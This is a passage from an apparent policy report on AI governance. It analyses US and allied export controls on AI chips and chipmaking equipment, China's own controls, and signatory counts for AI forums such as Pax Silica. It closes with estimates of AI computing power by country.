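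A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists two changes that mattered well beyond China. BIS extended the licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, to Macau and all 22 countries then under a US arms embargo. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has therefore needed a US licence for such chips since the rule took effect in November 2023.

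BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published that December, extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory, including Samsung's, and to chip-making equipment that companies in other countries build with American technology. BIS exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The United States thus left licensing to the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose countries have the most important toolmakers, but kept direct control over toolmakers in South Korea and Taiwan.

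### The diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted every country into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | No licence for most sales |
| 2 | About 150 others | Presumption of approval, up to a quota |
| 3 | Arms-embargoed countries, including China | Presumption of denial |

BIS's quotas allowed a typical tier 2 country to import chips totalling 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and cloud companies that accepted security conditions could apply for separate allowances. The model with 10¹² parameters in the earlier example needed 100,000 H100s for four weeks, so a tier 2 country using its whole quota could have trained it in eight weeks. The rule would therefore have limited the number of such models a country could train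 and serve more than its ability to train one.

The rule also put export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

Full compliance was due on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, during which some companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May 2026 in which BIS had to remind exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences.

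BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights. It kept one of the more far-reaching parts, which applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination. BIS can therefore still require an American licence for these chips to go to countries that escaped the quotas.

### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limits. That summer the administration reversed course and agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales.

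Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse any application to send advanced AI chips to China. Under a rule issued that month, it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 and MI325X qualify, but the B200 does not. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the limit.

The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

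- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access

If AMD had sold 100,000 MI325X chips to American customers, it could send at most 50,000 to China. The cap rises with domestic sales, so it limits how many chips China gets relative to the United States more than it limits the total China gets.

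The easier review applies only to chips that leave from the United States for users in China or Macau. TSMC makes many of these chips in Taiwan, and exports straight from there to China still face a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, the chips have to come to the United States first, which exposes them to a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the government raised this tariff in parallel, using the same performance thresholds. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia also still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper it became easier for a Chinese company to get an H200 at home than abroad.

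### The remote-access rule

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on one in another country over the internet. For years, American export law did not cover this. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, and repeated this in 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that industry relied widely on these opinions. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought BIS did not already have it.

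BIS's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips themselves and mostly avoids the question of whether remote access is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Because a transfer includes a change of use, a data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence before it takes on enough Chinese customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old position considerably but doesn't overturn it.

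"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H100, or with its 334th B200. If chips achieve half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes, 758 H100s would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than eight years to reach California's. The rule therefore covers rentals far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, partly because BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and perhaps also because a customer could spread its work over many sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked" data centres that share work and data as one system.

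BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these older arrangements are contestable.

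The other main part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. This warning puts pressure on governments that had no part in drafting the rule to help enforce it.

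The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which was unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The United States writes these rules, but the part of its government that drafts them can change.

### The Netherlands and Japan

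EUV machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with possible military uses. The list largely follows that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of 42 countries. Under EU law, each member state decides on its own companies' export licences. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

EU law also lets a member state add goods to a national list for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands has done this in three steps. The first took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, and certain tools for depositing thin films. For the immersion machines, the list sets a limit on dedicated chuck overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine can align one layer of a chip with the next. The 2023 limit was 1.5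 nanometres, which covered the NXT:2000i and later models.

ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i are slightly less accurate and were not on the first list. The United States claimed authority over them in October 2023 by lowering the permitted share of American content to zero for machines going to advanced Chinese factories. The zero limit did not apply, however, if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did so on 7 September 2024 by raising its overlay limit to 2.4 nanometres, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export these models. In April 2025 the Dutch government added measuring and inspection equipment to its list.

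As a co-writer of the rules, the Dutch government gained the right to decide on each licence, but only by restricting exports of the same machines as the United States.

Japan's list took effect on 23 July 2023 and contains 23 types of equipment:

| Stage of chip-making | Types of equipment |
|---|---|
| Depositing thin films | 11 |
| Lithography and related steps | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching | 3 |
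| Heat treatment | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

The lithography group includes advanced immersion machines and the coating tools for EUV printing. Japan has since added other items. Its list is broader than the first Dutch one, as expected, since Japanese firms make tools for almost every step of chipmaking.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese list mentions China. Dutch exporters need a licence for any destination outside the EU, while Japan has a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Both governments can therefore describe their controls as neutral, but the practical effect depends on which licence applications they refuse.

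### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan requires licences to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and it keeps its own list of restricted foreign organisations. It added Huawei and SMIC to that list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply either with these commodities. The United States had put both on its Entity List years earlier.

American rules have more influence on what TSMC can make and for whom. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) created a presumption that any advanced logic chip from a foundry is a restricted AI chip. The foundry needs a licence to deliver the chip unless it can overcome this presumption. An April amendment (BIS, 2026) lists three ways to do so, which rely on BIS-approved designers, BIS-approved packaging companies, or designers that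 count as "authorised" under set criteria.

Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a phone chip and wants TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make it. Even if the chip is far below the TPP limit, TSMC has to show this by a route that BIS, an American agency, accepts. The November 2026 rule reduced the number of routes for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore.

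South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, and a separate law requires companies to notify the government or get its approval before transferring "national core technologies" abroad. These include methods for making advanced memory. The government can stop Samsung or SK Hynix from sharing technology with a Chinese partner, but it cannot guarantee that their factories in China will keep receiving equipment.

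For some years, those factories could import American tools under a standing authorisation, without separate licences. At the end of 2025, BIS withdrew it from three sites in China, two belonging to SK Hynix and one to Samsung, and replaced it with approvals that last a year. The factories still operate, but they now depend on the US government renewing those approvals.

### China's own controls

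China's strongest controls are on materials. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced controls on five more, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. Foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. The ministry would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, case by case.

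This closely resembles the American system, which also has a share-of-value test and special treatment for advanced chips. The 0.1% threshold is far stricter than the usual American threshold of 25%, although the United States uses a zero threshold for some goods.

China suspended the October measures in November 2025 as part of a deal that Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes as an exchange for the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension ends on the same day. Other measures have their own dates:

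| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths and reach over foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |

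Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters still have to apply to the ministry before supplying the 16 organisations, even though the ban is suspended. Accounts of the rare-earth licences differ. Squire Patton Boggs read China's promise of general licences for American customers as effectively ending some older controls, whereas Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a short newsletter article, reports that the seven elements still need case-by-case licences. Both may be right, since general licences for some buyers could exist alongside individual ones for the rest.

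On 16 October 2026 China proposed its first broad export controls on AI technology itself. The proposal would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists 14 of the 40 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

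The draft would cover a Chinese company that installs a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners who use the model through a website, app or programming interface would fall outside the rules. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek could therefore keep selling access to its models worldwide, and its published models would remain available.

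China's proposal would control the transfer of a model but not remote access to it, while the American rule of the following month restricts remote access to chips even when the chips stay where they are. Each approach suits its country's position, since Chinese developers want foreign users for their models and American officials want to deny Chinese developers computing power.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final rules appear, exporters must register certain overseas technology transfers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not directed at any country.

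### A lithography machine sold to a Chinese factory

Suppose ASML wants to sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips and is on the US Entity List. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, using lenses from Zeiss in Germany and some other parts from the United States.

| Possible licence | Is it needed? | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| German, for sending the lenses to ASML | No, because the trade is within the EU | Nobody |
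| Dutch, for the machine | Yes, since September 2024 | Dutch government |
| American, because of the machine's US parts | Only if controlled US parts exceed 25% of its value | BIS |
| American, under the foreign direct product rule | No, while the Netherlands has its exemption | BIS, if it ends the exemption |
| American, for spare parts sent from the United States | Yes, because the factory is on the Entity List | BIS |
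| Japanese, for other tools in the factory | Yes, if they are on Japan's list | Japanese government |
| Chinese, for importing the machine | No export licence applies | Nobody |

The Dutch government decides first, and if it refuses, the sale cannot go ahead, whatever the United States decides. If it agrees, ASML has to calculate the value of the controlled American parts. If they account for less than 25% of the machine's value, US export law does not cover the machine as a whole. The factory's place on the Entity List does not change that, because the list applies only to items that US law already covers. American engineers employed by ASML can normally work on the installation, because in 2023 BIS exempted the staff of companies based in allied countries from its restrictions on Americans.

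The factory will need replacement parts for years after the lithography machine is delivered, and any that ship from the United States require an American licence. It also needs tools for deposition, etching and cleaning, many of which come from American or Japanese firms. A Dutch licence for the lithography machine is much less useful if the American and Japanese governments refuse theirs.

The answer is different for other machines. The Dutch government would refuse a licence for an EUV machine. An older "dry" machine, which prints without the layer of water, is not on the Dutch list, so ASML could probably sell it without a licence unless officials had reason to suspect a military use. If ASML sold the NXT:1980i to a factory in Taiwan instead, it would still need a Dutch licence. It could also need a Chinese one if China let its October 2025 rule take effect and the machine contained enough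 Chinese rare earths.

No American rule can force the Dutch government to grant an export licence, but its freedom to grant one depends on an exemption that BIS wrote and can withdraw without asking for comments. The MATCH Act would limit that freedom by law if Congress passed it.

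## Counts of members and signatories

Counting which countries belong to which AI initiatives is a common way to show that a few countries run AI governance. The best-known count is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General chose in 2023. The count covers seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

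The seven are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are also the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies formed in the 1970s.

### How the UN's count works

The experts' sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
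- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial text from the Seoul summit (2024)

Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven. Two countries outside the G7, apparently Australia and Türkiye, scored six, so the G7 statement must have been the one initiative they missed. If it were excluded, nine countries would tie for first place with six out of six. Few people would name Türkiye as a country that writes the world's AI rules.

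The other initiatives are also linked. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, the G7 set up the Global Partnership, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts come from the same series of summits. A country in one of these groups had a good chance of being in the next.

The figure of 118 does not depend on the G7 statement, because every country that joined it had joined something else too. It is 61% of the UN's 193 members, and they are very unevenly spread:

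| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The count of 118 countries that belong to none of the groups depends on leaving out the UN's own texts. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. If the experts had added either one to their sample, no country would have scored zero, and those 118 countries would have scored one out of eight. The experts excluded the resolutions because they wanted to know who takes part in the smaller groups. Their finding that 118 countries are in none of seven selected groups is narrower than a finding that those countries have no part in AI governance.

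Kerry (2024) disputed the count in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He was responding to a leaked draft that contained the same figures as the final version. He argued that it "makes sense" for G7 members to lead because AI has advanced the most in their countries, and they have the most pressing need to act and the resources to do it. He also thought small groups of like-minded countries move faster than a body of 193 members.

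He also objected that the count misses indirect participation. The EU takes part in the G7, for example, and the G7 invites African Union leaders to its summits. He listed 19 countries of the Global South that had joined the OECD's work, the Global Partnership, the Bletchley Declaration or the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. The UN's sample did not include the Friends Group, a set of 53 countries that endorsed a G7 code of conduct for AI developers. Adding it would raise the counts for Brunei, Laos and Thailand from zero to one, though joining meant endorsing a code that the G7 had already finished.

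The final report gave two answers to this kind of argument. The first, about fairness, was that people affected by a technology should have a meaningful role in decisions about it, and many communities have had none. The second, a practical one, was that AI crosses borders, so rules that cover only some countries may fail to prevent a race to the bottom on safety, or to catch incidents that begin in one country and cause damage in another.

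Kerry's explanation fits the United States well but the rest of the pattern poorly. China, the second most important country in AI development, had joined only two of the seven initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, while Italy had joined all seven. If AI strength decided who took part, China would be near the top and Italy well below it. Membership of older diplomatic clubs seems to explain the top of the UN's ranking better than AI strength does. The advisory body's argument about fairness is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns who should have a say, and a country with a seat at a forum doesn't necessarily have a say in its decisions.

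### An updated count

Several new forums have appeared since 2024, and some of the older ones have grown.

| Forum | Date | Who has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations |
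| The institutes' network | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU |
| G7 | 1970s | Seven countries; the EU also takes part |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | 47, including the EU |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 2024 | Nine countries and the EU on the first day; more since |
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 |

The institutes' network is the group of government AI testing bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty here, so it is the only text that can bind countries in international law, and it can bind only those that have ratified it.

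The summit texts gained signatures as they moved away from safety. The Bletchley text was about severe risks from frontier models, while the Paris and New Delhi texts dealt mainly with access, development and the economic benefits of AI. Four summits are too few to prove that vaguer texts attract more governments, and the Paris and New Delhi summits were also open to many more governments. Still, the rise from 29 signatories to nearly 90 is not good evidence of growing agreement on how to regulate frontier AI.

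The next table shows which of the nine forums each of 14 governments has joined. Like the UN's count, it does not count an EU member as a signatory just because the EU has signed. The convention column covers signatures up to the end of 2025. The Pax Silica column uses the member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published on 25 June.

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | Institutes | G7 | OECD | Council of Europe | Pax Silica | Total |
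|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 |
| Canada | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 8 |
| United Kingdom | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |
| United States | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 8 |
| Australia | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 7 |
| France | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 7 |
| Germany | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | 7 |
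| Singapore | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 7 |
| South Korea | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 7 |
| Italy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 6 |
| Netherlands | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 6 |
| India | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | 5 |
| China | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Japan comes first, and the United States is behind it only because it refused to sign the Paris statement, as the United Kingdom also did. Small changes in method rearrange the top of the table:

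| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the Paris statement | Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States tie for first |
| Drop Pax Silica | Canada and Japan tie for first |
| Drop the G7 | Australia, Singapore and South Korea draw level with Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, one point behind Japan |
| Give EU members credit for the EU's signatures and its seat in the institutes' network | France, Germany and Italy join Japan on nine |
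| Add the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 | Japan has ten; the United Kingdom and the United States have nine |

A country's score can depend even on which text from a single summit is counted. At Seoul, leaders issued a declaration separate from the ministers' statement, and only ten countries and the EU joined it. If the declaration were counted instead of the statement, India and the Netherlands would each lose a point.

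The bottom of the table is more stable, and it shows the larger problem with this kind of count, which is that it does not measure control. China and Taiwan come last, though both are among the six governments that license the most important exports for AI. Taiwan scores zero because most governments do not recognise it as a state and these forums do not admit it. The Netherlands, another of the six, ties with Italy. Japan's score has some basis, since Japan licenses its own chip-making tools and, as Kerry notes, the G7's code for AI developers grew partly out of a Japanese project, but the count ranks Japan above the United States.

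### Pax Silica

Of the nine forums, Pax Silica is the closest to export rules. The US State Department launched it at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure AI supply chains among countries it trusts.

Sources disagree about who signed that day. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven signatories at the launch, and Taipei Times (2026) gives eight. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders. The most reliable list comes from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, whose government attended the summit. Published two days afterwards, MDDI (2025) names seven signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington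 think tank, gives the same seven. Some of the higher figures probably include governments that attended without signing, or that signed in the following weeks. The Netherlands, for example, signed only in June 2026.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* requires little of its signatories. In it the governments "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "believe", and the Singaporean ministry calls it non-binding. It covers topics from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". The passage nearest to export controls is about cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", so each country keeps the policy it already had. The declaration does not name China, though its complaints about overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" are ones that Western governments usually make about China.

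Membership grew quickly. At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, the European Commission signed for the EU, and Germany and the Netherlands signed individually. The State Department announced nine new parties, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten in the department's published list. The National names 21 members at that point, and ITIF counts 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's figure if Taiwan is not a signatory. In mid-September, Lithuania's foreign minister was still planning for the country to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

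Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a signatory. It takes part in the chip partnership under terms agreed with one member, the United States. In January 2026 representatives of the two signed a joint statement endorsing the Declaration's principles. The State Department published this as a separate document on US–Taiwan economic security, which the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* cites under its official title. Focus Taiwan (2026), part of Taiwan's national news agency, described Taiwan that June as a "non-signatory participant", and a deputy minister represented it at the summit.

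The June summit also produced a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, with a different and longer list of signatories. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) puts the number at 35 countries and regions. The statement supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment", and is the only Pax Silica text that bears directly on safety rules. MLex describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is looser than that. The governments "support" and "aim to champion" such policies, and nothing in the text would stop any of them from passing a safety law.

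### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to both Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the partners agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour.

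The United Kingdom is the only European signatory. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had all joined Pax Silica five months earlier, but none of them is among the ten signatories, and the Bureaucracy Times article, published on 3 December, mentions no later additions. The list does not show whether the three refused to sign or were not invited to the signing, which took place at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat".

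The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of technology. Bureaucracy Times points out that the text leaves open how any of this will happen. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

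One project could give Pax Silica more practical force. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would use AI to check cargo records and speed up shipments it rates as trustworthy. National authorities would still make customs decisions. Bean thinks the tracking data could help enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips, and notes that a later phase might include Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. If the system worked, the criteria for a trusted shipment would matter more than the list of signatories, because they would also affect shippers in countries that had not signed.

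Signing the Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco text did not exempt Singapore from American licence requirements for advanced AI chips. Singapore was a founding signatory of the declaration, in which the governments say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It signed the San Francisco text on 15 November, and four days later the United States began to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore. Singapore may still get licences more easily than a non-member would, but BIS decides whether to grant them.

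Bean, who supports the initiative, lists others' criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out obvious partners such as Canada and Mexico. He describes it as a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which the United States makes a separate arrangement with each partner. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten an "exclusive small circle" and argues that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. The commentary is propaganda, and China maintains strict export controls of its own, but it is right that membership is exclusive, because the State Department decides whom to invite.

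### Forums open to every country

To fix the gap it had measured, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2024 a scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, but scheduled the dialogue to meet once a year.

The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Its job is to produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Despite this margin, the vote did not change who may buy American chips or what American developers must publish.

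The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. All 193 member states can take part. Under the Assembly's resolution, each meeting results in a summary by the two countries that chair it, which no government has to accept or follow. Kerry had feared that the UN would become a "superstructure" over the smaller groups, but its mandate is much weaker than that.

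China has proposed a third open forum. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to include developing countries. The Chinese government wrote the action plan for global AI governance that came with the proposal. If many countries join, that will suggest they are interested in what China offers, such as training and access to technology. It won't show that they helped write anything, just as 25 signatures on the Pax Silica Declaration don't show that the signatories helped write it.

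Counts of members and signatories show which governments a forum admits and which of them endorse the result, but not who drafted it. The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 are the clearest case. According to Kerry, the United States led the one in March and China initiated the one in July. The whole membership adopted both, so a count gives Laos and the United States equal credit for each.

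## Measurements of chips, computing power and developers by country

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and its companies design nearly all of the chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of what is needed to manufacture them, and China refines most of the minerals. These shares explain fairly well which governments write export rules, but much less well which write safety rules, since the EU and the United Kingdom write safety rules despite having little computing power.

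### Where the computing power is

According to October 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch based the estimates on customs records and domestic production data. This method works because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most of the trade starts there. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported Epoch's findings that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though many of them are less powerful models.

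Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimated that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If the customs figures missed all of these chips, China's share would be nearer 15% than 10%.

A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts China's share at 15%, and it is one of the few sources with a figure for the EU. Some other estimates of national shares rest on lists of known machines, which leave out a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its list covered only 10–20% of world capacity.

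The American share is smaller on broader measures. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate for data centres of every kind, and *US AI imports surge, report finds* (Insurance Business) gives a count of buildings.

| What is measured | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | – |
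| Frontier AI computing power, 2025–26 (MUFG) | 75% | 15% | under 5% |
| Capacity of all data centres, 2025 (Richardson and colleagues) | 54% | – | – |
| Number of data centres (Insurance Business) | 45% | – | – |

All of these figures are based on location, as was a 2024 study by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, which mapped where public cloud companies had installed AI chips. But the company that runs a data centre is often foreign. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, and more than 150 countries have no such centres, according to International Telecommunication Union figures quoted in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). These figures seem to come from later Oxford work.

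Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public sources up to late 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the value. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value, and excluding that portion raises the American share of value to 75%. The sample has limited coverage of China, and the researchers had to use investment as a proxy for computing power.

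About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If American companies also run 48% of that share, it would add around 9 percentage points to the 72% on American soil. The US government could then reach roughly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, either because the data center is in the United States or because an American company operates it. This estimate combines two datasets and is only a rough guide.

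Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a rule on cloud companies can affect developers that own very little hardware.

### Developers, models and investment

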